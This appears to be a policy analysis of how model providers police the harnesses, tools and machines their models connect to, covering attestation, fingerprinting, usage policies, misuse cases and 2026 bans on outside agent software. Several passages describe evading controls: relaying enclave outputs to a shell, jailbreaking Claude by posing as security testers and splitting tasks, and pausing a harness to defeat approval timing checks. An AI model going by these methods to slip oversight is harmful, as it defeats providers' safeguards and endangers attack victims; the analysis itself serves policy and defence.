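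Speed is no longer a serious objection to running models in protected hardware. NVIDIA chips now extend the protected area to graphics processors and encrypt the links between them, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) puts the slowdown at under 7% for a model with 8 billion parameters and near zero for one with 70 billion. A purely mathematical alternative, which computes on encrypted data without decrypting it, often takes 1,000 to 100,000 times as long as normal computation.

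The hardware also has limits. *CloakLM* (2026) notes that weights sit unencrypted in the graphics processor's memory, where access controls protect them. The developer has to trust the manufacturer's controls to work for as long as the model is worth protecting, because a single decrypted copy could circulate indefinitely.

A developer could enforce part of the sample clause through attestation, by releasing the decryption key only to an enclave running an approved harness. The harness would either have no shell or require approval before each command. A user who altered it would fail attestation and get no key. The developer could also refuse keys to later versions, and nobody has that control over ordinary open weights.

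However, attestation covers only the software inside the enclave, and the model's answers must leave the enclave to be read. A small program outside could pass the commands in those answers to a shell and return the output as the next prompt. The approved harness could suppress all code, but programmers would then choose another model. The harness could also record that it received an approval, but not whether a person gave it. Users would have something closer to a hosted model running on their own hardware, because they could no longer inspect or fine-tune it. The ability to do so is among the main reasons for choosing open weights.

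*OML* (Cheng, Contente et al., 2024) proposes controlling each use of a model instead of each device. Before giving the model an input *x*, the user would send the model's owner a code *h(x)* computed from that input. The owner would return a token made with a secret key, and the model would answer well only if the token matched the input. Anyone holding the weights could remove a check placed around the model, so the check has to be built into the model's calculations in such a way that removing it would destroy the model. The paper proves that no such scheme can be perfectly secure against someone with unlimited computing power and unlimited authorised answers, who could reconstruct the model from the answers alone.

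Requiring the owner's permission for each use would let the owner cut off a known offender but would not help much in finding one. The code *h(x)* can hide the input from the owner, which protects the user's privacy. Even an owner who saw the whole input might not know what software received the answer.

### Which model, which harness, which tools

A developer that can't prevent a breach may still try to detect it. A checker could try to identify the model, the harness it runs in, or the tools attached to it. Compliance with the sample clause depends on the tools and on a person's approval, but most research has focused on identifying the model.

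Identification is fairly reliable when the checker has the weights file. *SELF* (2025) compares mathematical properties of two models' weights to test whether one model derives from the other. On a benchmark of 65 models from seven families, it recognised 97.9% of related models at a false-alarm rate of 1%. It missed one model that contained only a small share of another's weights. Such a method could show that a company had built its product on a restricted model if the company handed over the file.

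Licence terms can also get lost when one model is built on another. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) studied the configuration files and tags of 317,133 models on Hugging Face, where more than half of the licence entries were blank. The researchers filled the gaps with predictions and traced how licences changed from a model to those built on it. They found that 36.8% of the patterns of licence change were incompatible. In about a fifth of the conflicts, a licence with AI-specific restrictions was replaced by one not written for AI, a change that could easily remove a tool clause.

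A checker who doesn't have the model file can test the model by sending it prompts. *SetPrint* (2026) compares how two models' answers change when the prompts contain small typing errors, using 200 responses from each model. Cheng and colleagues plant fingerprints before release by training the model to give secret answers to secret prompts. They could add about 1,000 fingerprints to a model with roughly 7 billion parameters and keep its accuracy close to normal. In tests with up to 2,000 fingerprints, about half or more survived ordinary fine-tuning.

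In this scheme, companies that host the model sign a licence, put down a deposit and report every use. Testers then put secret fingerprint questions to public services. If a service gives the secret answer and has no record of permission for that query, the company loses its deposit. If a host leaves a fraction α of queries unreported, the chance of catching it with *n* fingerprint questions is 1 − (1 − α)ⁿ. A host that hid 5% of its queries would have a 99.4% chance of being caught after 100 questions. Testers cannot query a model on a private laptop, so *n* is zero there and so is the chance of detection. The scheme also detects only unreported use, so a host could report every query, connect the model to an unsupervised shell and keep its deposit.

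Identifying the harness requires evidence of how the agent acts. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) set up decoy services that attract AI agents carrying out cyberattacks and record what they do. From these records, they picked the right model out of 15 candidates 90% of the time on average. In a separate experiment, they picked the right harness out of four with 92% accuracy, using signs such as how long it let a command run and how it scheduled tool calls. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) looks for similar signs in the web traffic and browsing behaviour of agents that visit a test site. The study kept the model fixed where possible, so that any differences came from the agent software.

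The two questions cannot be fully separated. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (2026), which tries to verify which model a coding agent is using, notes that a harness changes both what the model does and what a checker sees, since tool events appear alongside the model's responses. It uses those events as further evidence of the model's identity.

| Technique | What the checker needs | Model | Harness | Tools |
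|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing weights (*SELF*) | The weights file | Yes | No | No |
| Questioning the model (*SetPrint*, Cheng and colleagues) | A service that answers | Yes | No | No |
| Decoy services (Pasquini and colleagues) | A visit from the agent | Usually | Usually, among known ones | Only signs of those used there |
| Web traffic (*Whose Agent Are You?*) | A visit from the agent | Not its aim | Its aim | Only signs of the browser |
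| Attested hardware | An enclave on the user's machine | Yes | If it runs inside | Only those inside |

The table omits filtering and tamper-resistant training because they change the model, but a checker cannot learn from them how it is used. Attestation comes closest to revealing every tool the model is connected to, but only if the user has agreed to run everything inside the enclave. None of the techniques can establish that a person approved a command.

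### What attackers already combine

In the autumn of 2026, attackers were openly connecting AI models to tools in ways that a tool clause would forbid. On 24 November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. According to Johnson (2026), in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, the attackers used automated frameworks originally written for red teaming, the practice of attacking a system to test its defences, and ran them with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers".

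An analyst at the security company CrowdStrike told a conference that older open models such as DeepSeek's worked well enough for many attackers, and that their safeguards were easy to overcome. In one attack, on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, the attacker gave only basic instructions and left the rest to the harness and the model. The agent found and exploited a weakness within 90 minutes.

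*UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC found the frameworks' tools offered nothing beyond what a typical attacker could already obtain, and that the weaknesses they exploited were familiar. The attackers gained speed, persistence and low cost by connecting a model to ordinary tools. This supports the case for caring about such connections, but a licence could do little about them, because people who break into computers are already committing a crime and many open models have no use restrictions to break.

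The frameworks are noisy on a network, so defenders can detect them easily, although the NCSC warns that later ones may be stealthier. With methods like those of Pasquini and colleagues, a victim might learn which model and harness an attacker had used. If the model ran on the attacker's own machine, its developer could do nothing with that information. Requests made through resold access still pass through the provider's servers, so the provider can look for the reseller's account and close it.

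## How hosted providers have policed what their models are connected to

In 2020, OpenAI began reviewing every application built on its models before it went live. It later switched to monitoring applications for misuse after launch, as Google and Anthropic also do. Providers have mostly acted against harmful purposes, regardless of which tools the customer used. In November 2026, however, Anthropic began setting engineering conditions for customers who let its models operate dangerous machines.

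### OpenAI's review of GPT-3 applications

When OpenAI opened its API in June 2020, GPT-3 only took in text and returned text. But a customer's software could pass that text to a mailing list or a social media account, and OpenAI was worried about spam and astroturfing (faking grassroots support). It therefore reviewed every application before it went live. OpenAI said that year that it asked how open-ended and risky the application was, who would use it and how the developer planned to deal with misuse. It considered applications especially easy to misuse if they could produce large amounts of any kind of text. A developer could make an application safer by restricting who could use it, filtering the output or keeping a human in the loop.

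More than 300 applications using GPT‑3 were live by March 2021, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021). Every developer had to add safeguards before launch, but human review was only one option, alongside measures such as rate limits and user verification.

OpenAI was stricter about social media. In February 2021 it clarified that it did not allow tweet and Instagram generators, according to the changelog in its *Usage policies* (2026). A developer who asked about the rule that September, in the forum thread *Can you use GPT-3 to help users write social content?*, understood it to cover any text ready to paste into social media. On that reading, the ban applied even if a person did the posting. By contrast, a reply that seems to come from OpenAI's staff in another thread, *Discrepency on Usage Guidelines*, allowed applications that help with script writing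 if a human stayed in the loop. In its *Sharing & publication policy*, OpenAI told people to check each output by hand before sharing it on social media.

This kind of review would suit the sample clause, because the developer has to describe the harness before anyone uses it and the provider can require approval. The provider would still depend on the developer to describe the software honestly and leave it unchanged after approval. Developers had to build an application before they knew whether OpenAI would allow it. Tingiris (2021) warned readers of *Exploring GPT-3* that they could find out only by submitting it.

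OpenAI phased out the process in steps. In November 2021 it removed the waiting list for GPT-3, crediting better safeguards, but kept the review (OpenAI, 2021). In October 2022 it let developers launch without waiting for approval, provided they followed the policies. On 9 November it stopped asking them to register their applications and from then on relied on automated and manual monitoring. OpenAI gave no reason for the two 2022 changes in its changelog. Scale was probably one reason, since tens of thousands of developers were already building on the API in early 2021.

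*Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that OpenAI had stopped "hundreds of actors" from misusing GPT-3 in about two years. The company had prepared mainly for political disinformation and malware, but it also found people promoting dubious medical products and role-playing racist fantasies. OpenAI did not break the number down or estimate how many customers it had stopped by mistake. It deliberately set its content filter to err on the side of caution, which produced more false alarms, but it did not give a false alarm rate.

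In the same account, OpenAI admitted that it had reacted more slowly to misuse where it had no clear policy, so a written tool clause can help a provider act even if some users ignore it. OpenAI had also capped the length of GPT-3's output, because earlier influence campaigns had relied on long misleading articles. It learned only by running a pilot study of longer texts that the caps had little effect on violations. A tool clause that limits a technical feature can easily fail to prevent the misuse it targets.

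### A campaign bot and a motorised gun

In January 2024 OpenAI banned the developer of a bot that imitated Dean Phillips, a congressman running for the Democratic presidential nomination. Reuters' *OpenAI suspends bot developer for Congressman Dean Phillips* (2024), which relayed a Washington Post story, described the ban as the company's first action over misuse in a political campaign. OpenAI said the developer had knowingly broken its ban on political campaigning. The violation was easy to identify because the bot's purpose was obvious.

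A year later OpenAI cut off a developer who had connected its model to a weapon. Kowatek's *Viral ChatGPT-powered sentry gun gets shut down by OpenAI* reports that an engineer known online as sts_3d had been posting videos of a motorised swivel chair since August 2024, and by November had turned it into a mount that could aim and fire a gun. In January 2025 a new video showed the gun taking spoken orders through OpenAI's Realtime API, which handles live speech. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Shuts Down Developer Who Made AI-Powered Gun Turret* says the engineer announced an attack from the front left and front right, and the rifle swung round and fired at the nearby walls. The videos showed only blanks and simulated lasers.

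OpenAI ended the developer's access within days of the video attracting wide attention. Tangermann quotes the company in *OpenAI Cuts Off Engineer Who Created ChatGPT-Powered Robotic Sentry Rifle* as saying that it "proactively identified this violation" and told the developer to stop. In the statement, OpenAI does not say whether it found the gun in its own traffic or on Reddit, or how long the model had been connected to it.

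OpenAI would have had difficulty recognising the gun from the traffic alone. It received speech and returned the model's response, while the motors and the rifle were in the developer's workshop. People also talk about being under attack when they play video games, and software that turns a motor to a given angle might be pointing a camera. Once OpenAI knew about the gun, it did not need a rule about tools, because its policies already covered weapons. Closing the account stopped the developer from using OpenAI's model, but many other models could probably do the simple task of turning a short spoken order into a direction.

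### Stolen keys on Microsoft's servers

Closing an account works less well when the person misusing it is not the customer. Microsoft hosts OpenAI's models for other businesses as Azure OpenAI. In late July 2024 it discovered that somebody was producing illicit images with its customers' API keys, the secret codes that identify a customer's requests. ITPro's *Microsoft files suit against threat actors abusing AI services* reports that Microsoft found the thieves had collected the keys from public websites. ChannelE2E's *Microsoft sues hackers over alleged use of breached Azure OpenAI services* dates the abuse to July and August.

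Microsoft sued ten people in a federal court in Virginia on 19 December, nearly five months after the discovery. CyberScoop's *Microsoft moves to disrupt hacking-as-a-service scheme that's bypassing AI safety measures* reports that the group had already made "thousands" of images by then. A temporary restraining order let Microsoft take over the group's web domain and redirect its traffic to the company's investigators.

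Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes a network in which some members built the software, others adapted it and resold access with instructions, and buyers used it to make images, including sexual images of celebrities without their consent. Microsoft's amended complaint named developers in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam, according to Akin Gump's *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use*.

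Microsoft noted that its terms prohibited the images, but it based its claims on other law, including the federal hacking statute, trademark law and racketeering law. It also claimed circumvention of access controls and interference with contracts, as Blizzard had against the maker of Glider. This made sense because someone who steals a key may never have accepted the terms attached to it. The same claims would be much weaker against a paying customer who connected the model to an unsupervised shell, because that customer has permission to use the service and has only breached its terms.

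### The espionage campaign run through Claude Code

The most serious of these cases involved Claude Code, a harness that Anthropic itself supplies. In mid-September 2025 the company detected a spying operation by a group it attributes to the Chinese state. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group had built a system around Claude Code and connected it to other tools, some of which ran commands on remote machines or controlled a browser. The tools were mostly standard, freely available security software.

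The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that the group had broken into a handful of them. During a ten-day investigation, Anthropic banned accounts as it found them, warned affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It published its findings in November. The bans could not undo what the intruders had already done. They had taken data and passwords, and there was evidence that they had handed their access to other teams. Anthropic did not give the campaign's start date, so the delay before detection is unknown.

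The operators had avoided detection at first by telling Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. They also split the operation into small tasks that each looked harmless alone. Anthropic's policy allows security testing if the system's owner has agreed to it. A real tester might make the same requests with the same tools, so a list of connected tools would have revealed little. Anthropic says the attack was eventually detected because it was sustained.

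Claude did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work. In one sequence, it worked for one to four hours, and the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the next stage. This would clearly have broken the sample clause, and Anthropic could see the breach from its side. At its peak, the system carried out several operations per second, faster than anyone could approve them. Claude also took in far more data than it produced as text, which suggested to Anthropic that it was analysing stolen files rather than writing explanations for a person to read.

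Timing can therefore expose the most blatant breaches of an approval rule, even though the provider cannot see the approval screen. A patient attacker could defeat the check by making the harness pause between commands, though this would slow the attack. Approval would also have done little to protect the victims here, because the spies were the ones giving it. It can catch a model's mistakes, such as the passwords Claude sometimes reported that did not work, but it can only slow down a user who wants the harmful result.

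### Anthropic's rules for agents

Anthropic revised its usage policy in the same month that it detected the campaign. Neowin's *Anthropic updates policy to tackle new agentic AI risks* describes the new attention to agents and a separate help page with examples. That page, Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy*, forbids using agents to track people without notice or consent, create phishing sites, overwhelm servers or install malware without authorisation. Nearly all of its rules restrict what agents are used for. The rule closest to a ban on a tool forbids agents to use facial recognition software or websites, without specifying a purpose.

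Anthropic revised the policy again a year later. Its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), published on 8 October, explains that Claude had taken on longer and more independent work, and that the new version adds controls for physical actions Claude takes autonomously. The new version took effect on 12 November.

Anthropic's general rule on agents makes users responsible for ensuring that everything their agents do through "tools, browsers, or connected systems" complies with its policy. A customer whose agent breaks into a website cannot avoid responsibility by saying that the model chose to do it. But the rule lets customers connect any tool. Giving Claude an unsupervised shell does not break the rule unless the agent then does something the policy forbids, and accidentally deleting its owner's files may not count.

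The 2026 version also extends human review beyond consumer-facing uses. A qualified person must review any high-risk recommendation about an individual before anyone acts on it, so a company that screens job applicants internally has to comply.

### Conditions for connecting Claude to machines

The rules on physical actions go further. They apply when hardware acts on Claude's output without human approval and is dangerous in one of six ways. It might move through a space where people may be present, apply enough force to injure someone, control hazardous energy or materials, act on a human body, control safety systems such as fire alarms, or run an industrial process in which a fault could hurt people. Anthropic then sets three conditions:

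- A qualified person must be able to watch the equipment and stop it at any time.
- The equipment must stop or stay in a safe state when that person intervenes, or when it loses its connection to Anthropic's service.
- The equipment, or a controller that works independently of the model's output, must enforce any limits that keep it safe, such as limits on speed, force or temperature.

Suppose a workshop lets Claude direct a robot arm near its staff. To meet the third condition, the workshop has to set the maximum speed in the arm's own controller, so that the arm ignores a command to go faster. A prompt telling the model never to move the arm quickly would not be enough, because the model might make a mistake or follow an instruction that an attacker had hidden in its input. The workshop also needs a stop button, somebody competent to press it, and an arm that halts if the internet connection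 fails.

This rule is a real condition on connection because it depends on what the hardware can do. The workshop would be in breach as soon as it ran the arm without a stop button, even if the owner meant well and nobody got hurt. An inspector could check the setup before the first job. Unlike Anthropic's bans on harmful purposes, the rule also requires specific engineering in the equipment and the software around the model.

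The exclusions keep the rule from covering harmless devices. They exempt household appliances where the worst outcome is discomfort or inconvenience, systems that only monitor equipment, and laboratory robots that handle non-hazardous materials inside enclosed instruments. They also exempt commands that a qualified person reviews before the equipment carries them out. This last exemption does not quite match the main rule, which applies only to action "without human approval" and does not require the approver to be qualified. A workshop could argue that it escapes the rule if any employee clicks "yes" before each movement. People approve prompts readily, so that reading would remove much of the protection.

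This approach would suit a shell better than the sample clause does. A drafter could allow an agent to run commands unsupervised if it works in an isolated environment where separate software limits its access to files and the network, and if a person can halt it. Such a rule would not be undermined by approval fatigue, and it would permit most of the coding work that the sample clause slows or forbids, while limiting the damage from a mistake.

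Anthropic could check little of this from its own servers, because the traffic does not show the stop button or the person beside it. It could test the second condition by cutting the connection, but it could not see whether the arm halted. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, a commentary on an earlier version of the agent rule, makes the same general point that enforcement depends on how each operator implements the rule.

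Anthropic would have to ask for evidence such as test reports or certificates, which at least one of its customer agreements allows. If it learned of a breach, it could warn the customer or slow, suspend or end the service. Losing the service would probably matter to a factory that had built a production line around Claude, so the rule may influence large customers even without inspections, though it would do less to deter a hobbyist with a drone.

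### OpenAI's and Google's current policies

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) prohibited automating high-stakes "decisions" in sensitive areas without human review. OpenAI's latest policy, in force since 20 November 2026, refers to "actions", including transactions, submissions and other steps that materially affect a person's rights, safety or access to services. The rule now more clearly covers an agent that files a benefits claim or moves someone's savings, even if a person made the underlying decision. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) presents the change as a clarification.

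OpenAI's rule covers areas including critical infrastructure and the safety components of products, so it applies to some of the same machines as Anthropic's. But it requires only "human review", without specifying who must review what, and does not require emergency stops or independent limits.

OpenAI's stricter guidance for its own agent product, *Using ChatGPT agent in line with our policies* (2025), tells users not to automate stock trading or other investment transactions, and makes no exception for a supervised agent. Customers who build a custom version of ChatGPT may connect it to outside services, but OpenAI's *Service terms* make them responsible for ensuring that those connections follow its rules for app developers. OpenAI can remove these custom versions at any time, without notice and without proving that a particular connection was unsafe.

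Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) is the least specific of the three. It requires human supervision of automated decisions that harm people's rights in high-risk areas such as employment and healthcare, but contains no rule about tools or machines. The supervision requirement may not cover a robot arm that injures a worker, because the injury is not obviously the result of a decision about the worker's rights. Google could probably still rely on its general bans on dangerous and harmful activities if somebody used Gemini to operate a weapon. Google uses both automated systems and human reviewers to look for violations, according to its support page, *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*.

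### What reaches the provider

The evidence available to a provider varies a great deal with the fact it wants to establish:

| Fact to establish | Evidence the provider receives | What stays on the customer's side |
|---|---|---|
| The model has a shell or controls a machine | Tool descriptions, commands and returned results | The code or equipment behind the tool |
| A person approves each command | The speed and timing of requests | The approval screen and the person's attention |
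| A person can stop the equipment | Usually nothing | The switch and the person |
| Limits work independently of the model | Perhaps an error message when a controller refuses a command | The controller and its settings |
| The sender is the real customer | The account, the API key and patterns of use | Who holds the key |

The first row is the most promising for a provider that wants to enforce the sample clause, because shell commands are recognisable in the traffic. The provider could ask every account with heavy shell traffic how it handles approval. It would then face the problem in the second row, because many harmless coding agents work quickly and without supervision.

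The published figures don't show how accurately providers make such judgements. Anthropic's report on the espionage campaign doesn't include the number of accounts it banned. Malpedia, a catalogue of malicious software, links 37 of Anthropic's code names for threat groups to the company's misuse report of September 2026, but that count doesn't include the groups that escaped notice or the innocent customers who lost access. A provider enforcing a tool clause would need both numbers, since even a low error rate would affect many people if the clause covered ordinary programming.

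Providers can learn more by asking questions before they grant access, as Anthropic does through programmes that vet applicants for some security and biology work. OpenAI has brought back prior approval for intermediary platforms that give other people direct access to its models. These platforms can hide the final user from OpenAI, much as the resellers of stolen Azure keys did from Microsoft. Companies that only build OpenAI's models into their own applications do not need this approval, so OpenAI has not restored the general review it ran for GPT-3. Providers also know more about harnesses they wrote themselves, and in 2026 Anthropic and Google barred outside harnesses from their subscriptions.

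## The 2026 bans on outside agent software for Claude and Gemini subscriptions

Anthropic and Google each sell subscriptions that let people use its models in its own coding agent for a flat monthly price. Both companies cut off subscribers who connected these plans to agents written by other people. This is the closest any restriction has come to a release term that specifies which harness a model may run in, and the companies could enforce it from their own servers. But they wanted to control cost and reliability, and Anthropic continued to sell the same models through its API for use in any harness.

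The dispute centred on two open-source programs, OpenCode and OpenClaw. OpenCode is one of the coding agents that Liu and Han compared with Claude Code. OpenClaw, which the programmer Peter Steinberger first released as Clawdbot, runs shell commands and opens files on its owner's computer. The sample clause is aimed at this kind of software, though neither company cited unsupervised commands as its reason for the ban.

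### How a provider ties a login to its own software

An API customer uses a key and pays for all the text the model processes. A subscriber logs in instead. *Appendix G*, an analysis of Claude Code's source code, traces the login, which follows a common standard called OAuth:

1. Claude Code opens a page on Anthropic's website, where the subscriber logs in and authorises the program.
2. The website sends a one-time code back to Claude Code.
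3. Claude Code exchanges that code for two credentials, an access token and a refresh token. (These have nothing to do with the tokens in which providers measure text.)
4. Claude Code attaches the access token to its requests, so that Anthropic's servers know whose subscription to charge. When the access token expires, the refresh token obtains a new one without another login.

An extra check, PKCE, ensures that only the program that began the login can complete the exchange in step 3, but it gives no protection afterwards. An ordinary access token identifies the subscriber but not the program sending it, so other software on the same computer could also use it.

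A provider that wants to confine the token to its own program therefore has to look for other signs, such as how the program identifies itself, whether its requests follow the usual pattern, and whether they come with telemetry, the diagnostic data that the official program reports. None of these signs is proof, because they all come from a computer that the user controls. According to VentureBeat, OpenCode and similar tools had been posing as the official client.

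### Anthropic's block in January

On 9 January 2026, subscribers found that OpenCode and Clawdbot could no longer connect to Claude. Thariq Shihipar, who works on Claude Code, said that Anthropic had "tightened our safeguards against spoofing the Claude Code harness". The company had given no warning, and PiunikaWeb (2026), a technology news site, found no public explanation when it first reported the failures.

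Shihipar's explanation was that outside harnesses produced unusual traffic without telemetry, which made it harder for Anthropic to find faults, set usage limits and help customers. He said that users often blamed the model when such a harness failed, and that the API was the supported way to connect other software.

Many developers suspected that the real reason was money. VentureBeat quotes one who estimated that a month of Claude Code could easily use more than $1,000 worth of API access, when the most expensive subscription cost $200. Anthropic's own program limited how fast subscribers used their allowance, whereas an outside agent could write, test and fix code all night. Later analysis supports the suspicion. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that a $200 Claude plan could use $8,000 worth of API access in June, and *Anthropic Subscriptions Offer 5x+ More Value Than OpenAI* (Megalaa,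 Kan and Patel, 2026) describes subscriptions across the industry as highly subsidised. Both explanations could be true, since a company that loses money on its heaviest users also has to keep the service running for everyone else.

During the block, Anthropic's abuse filters also banned some accounts automatically, which Shihipar acknowledged was a mistake. By 10 January the company had lifted all the bans it knew of. It did not publish how many there were, so outsiders cannot calculate the error rate. The quick reversal kept the harm small, but a programmer who depends on an agent for paid work may lose a day's income.

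Outside developers responded almost at once. One user posted a patch that he expected to work "for a while". OpenCode's developers launched their own $200 plan, which reportedly reached Claude through a business API, and released a version that accepted ChatGPT subscriptions. Some users cancelled their Claude plans and moved their work elsewhere, but the evidence is mostly angry posts, which don't show how many left.

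### What the written terms allow

Shihipar had promised a clearer policy, and Anthropic clarified its terms in February. The version of Anthropic's *Legal and compliance* in force by November says that subscription logins support "ordinary use of Claude Code and other native Anthropic applications". Developers who build products on Claude should use API keys. They may not offer a Claude login in their own applications, send requests through a subscriber's plan on that person's behalf, or collect and store login credentials. Anthropic reserves the right to enforce these rules without notice.

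Other companies may still include Claude Code in their products if they install it exactly as Anthropic publishes it, leave its login methods intact, and let each user pay Anthropic or an approved cloud provider directly. This rule is much easier to define than the sample clause. An inspector could compare the installed file with the published one, without having to decide whether a Python interpreter counts as a shell.

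It is less clear what individual subscribers may do. Anthropic's *Legal and compliance* places Free, Pro and Max users under its consumer terms, and Team, Enterprise and API users under its commercial terms, so subscribers have accepted a contract. But the most specific prohibitions are addressed to developers, and Anthropic's help pages still describe outside apps that draw on a subscriber's limits. The rules are consistent if an outside app may start Anthropic's own software on the subscriber's computer but may not handle the login itself.

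A developer who publishes a free harness without using Anthropic's services may have no contract with the company. Anthropic can still refuse the harness's requests if it can recognise them.

### April to October: a ban in stages

Some subscribers were still using their plans in outside agents after the January checks. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts off third-party tools like OpenClaw for Claude subscribers* (2026) reports that Anthropic announced its plans would no longer cover OpenClaw and similar tools from 5 April. Subscribers could still log in through these tools but had to buy extra usage or supply an API key. Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code, said that "our subscriptions weren't built for the usage patterns of these third-party tools" and that Anthropic had to prioritize capacity for customers of its own products and API.

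To soften the change, Anthropic offered a one-time credit worth a month's subscription, discounts on extra usage, and refunds for those who wanted to leave. This did little to help heavy users. Forrester's *OpenClaw Is Dead — Long Live OpenClaw* calculated that continuing to use the agent for coding, reviewing documents and organising files would cost $25 to $50 a day, and called that unacceptable.

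Steinberger accused Anthropic of copying popular features from OpenClaw and then shutting out the original. He and an investor had tried to change the company's mind but won only a week's delay. He had an interest in the matter because he had joined OpenAI in February. Anthropic did benefit if people returned to Claude Code. But Cherny had personally contributed improvements that made OpenClaw cheaper to run through the API, and Anthropic would have had little reason to help OpenClaw's users pay less for Claude if it had mainly wanted to destroy the program.

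Anthropic relaxed the rule within weeks. OpenClaw reported in its April documentation, quoted by the technology site KOCPC, that Anthropic staff had allowed it to use Claude Code's command-line program again. OpenClaw could do this with `claude -p`, a command that lets another program give Claude Code a task and collect the answer. The subscription login stayed inside Anthropic's software, while OpenClaw controlled the prompts and handled the replies.

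In May, Anthropic announced a broader return of outside agents, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic reinstates OpenClaw and third-party agent usage on Claude subscriptions* (2026). From 15 June, their usage would draw on a separate monthly credit. The Decoder's *Claude subscriptions get separate budgets for programmatic use* reports that the credit would be $20 to $200, depending on the plan, and that Anthropic would deduct usage at full API prices. The credit would also have covered `claude -p` and the Agent SDK, Anthropic's package for building agents, both of which had drawn on the subsidised plan limits. Many subscribers therefore saw the return as a price rise. Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* reports that some replied to the announcement by saying they would switch to OpenAI's Codex.

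Anthropic paused the separate credit on 15 June, and it never took effect. Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* (2026) confirmed that the Agent SDK, `claude -p` and outside apps would still use ordinary subscription limits. The Decoder's *Anthropic backs off unpopular billing overhaul as price war with OpenAI looms* (2026) suggests that Anthropic's planned stock-market listing and possible price cuts at OpenAI influenced the decision. Anthropic said only that it wanted the plan to better match actual usage.

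In October Anthropic added API credits without changing the subscription limits. According to *Monthly API credits for Max and Team plans*, a Max subscriber receives $100 or $200 a month, depending on the plan, to use with an API key. The $200 credit would cover the Forrester writer's agent for four to eight days. Subscribers can spend the credit in their own harness, which shows that Anthropic had little objection to outside harnesses when the usage was paid for at full price.

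### OpenAI's opposite policy

OpenAI treated the same demand as a chance to gain customers. In January it worked with OpenCode to let ChatGPT subscribers use their plans there, and it publicly supported other outside tools. After Anthropic's April announcement, an OpenAI employee hinted that the company would keep supporting OpenClaw. Axios reports that in May chief executive Sam Altman offered new business customers two months of free Codex use.

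OpenAI could afford this more easily. The Decoder judged that Anthropic probably handled most of OpenClaw's traffic because it had the strongest models at the time, and questioned whether OpenAI could keep its prices if demand for its models grew as much. In their October tests, Megalaa and colleagues found that Anthropic's subscriptions offered more than five times the value of OpenAI's. A provider with lower usage limits loses less when an outside agent uses up the whole allowance.

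OpenAI's willingness to accept outside harnesses, along with price and usage limits, still put competitive pressure on Anthropic. Megalaa and colleagues attribute part of a surge in Codex use to OpenAI's generosity, and say that this forced Anthropic to repeatedly withdraw planned subscription cuts.

### Google's ban and the terms of 1 December

Antigravity is Google's coding agent for its Gemini models. In February, Google cut off subscribers who had used their Antigravity access through OpenClaw and similar tools. Varun Mohan, who leads the product, said that a "massive increase in malicious usage" had degraded the service for other customers, according to VentureBeat's *Google clamps down on Antigravity malicious usage cutting off OpenClaw users*. He acknowledged that some affected users had not known about the rule. Google presented the problem as limited capacity, not security, and "malicious"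 was a strong word for people who had connected an agent to a service for which they paid up to $250 a month.

*Google Antigravity · AI Agents · 2026* (2026) quotes an earlier version of Google's FAQ, which explicitly barred subscribers from using software such as Claude Code, OpenClaw and OpenCode to access Antigravity. Google could suspend or terminate "your account" for breaking this rule, but it was unclear which account that meant.

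Google said it had cut only Antigravity access, but PiunikaWeb reported that some users had lost their whole Google accounts and others could no longer use Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent. One user posted an email about their disabled account. It cited a policy violation but didn't mention OpenClaw, so the cause remains uncertain. In the forum thread *Appeal for API access disabled / Lost access to gemini-cli/Antigravity*, a reply on Google's behalf later announced a "system-wide automated unban" of accounts caught in the action against outside tools. The scale of the reversal suggests that Google had banned more people than it wanted to keep out.

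In November, developers again feared losing their entire accounts. On the 28th, a developer named Noah posted a notice saying that Google had disabled his account and would consider deleting it. According to Copes (2026), in *Google Antigravity and Gemini Neon*, Noah triggered Google's fraud checks by activating a gifted trial on an account he had not used for some time. Other developers assumed that Antigravity was to blame, and some said they were afraid to use their Gemini subscriptions, but both Noah and Google confirmed that Antigravity was not involved. Google restored the account by the next day and called the lock a "false positive".

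Google nevertheless rewrote the Antigravity terms on 1 December. The old clause threatened suspension or termination of a user's Antigravity or Gemini CLI accounts. Sharma (2026) reports in *Google makes an important promise after account ban controversy* that the new clause limits the penalty to Antigravity access, provides a way to appeal, and promises "no impact on your broader Google account". The promise should also make the rule easier to enforce fairly, because a user suspended by mistake would keep their email and photos.

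The new terms also explicitly let other agents call Antigravity, provided they run Google's program unmodified. For example, an outside coding agent can start Antigravity with the command `agy -p`, give it part of a job and use the result. Outside software still may not take the login credential and contact Gemini directly, give others access to the model through a proxy, or pool several people's accounts. Google had already interpreted the old terms in much this way, saying on its developer forum that starting the official program from a code editor was allowed and that the restriction was aimed at people who harvested credentials or resold access.

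### What the providers actually controlled

These bans met several of the tests that licences for open-weight models fail. Subscribers had accepted a contract, and the providers could recognise many outside harnesses and refuse their requests without going to court. The January patch and the continued use of outside agents until April show that the checks were imperfect, but Anthropic could change them at any time.

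However, the providers mainly controlled who could use a subsidised login. The same copy of OpenClaw, with the same shell and no human approval, could still use Claude through an API key. The experiments that changed only the harness suggest that moving a user between competent harnesses with similar tools would have little effect on what the model could do. The ban could reduce how much an agent did, because its owner now had to pay for each step, but a rich user could carry on as before.

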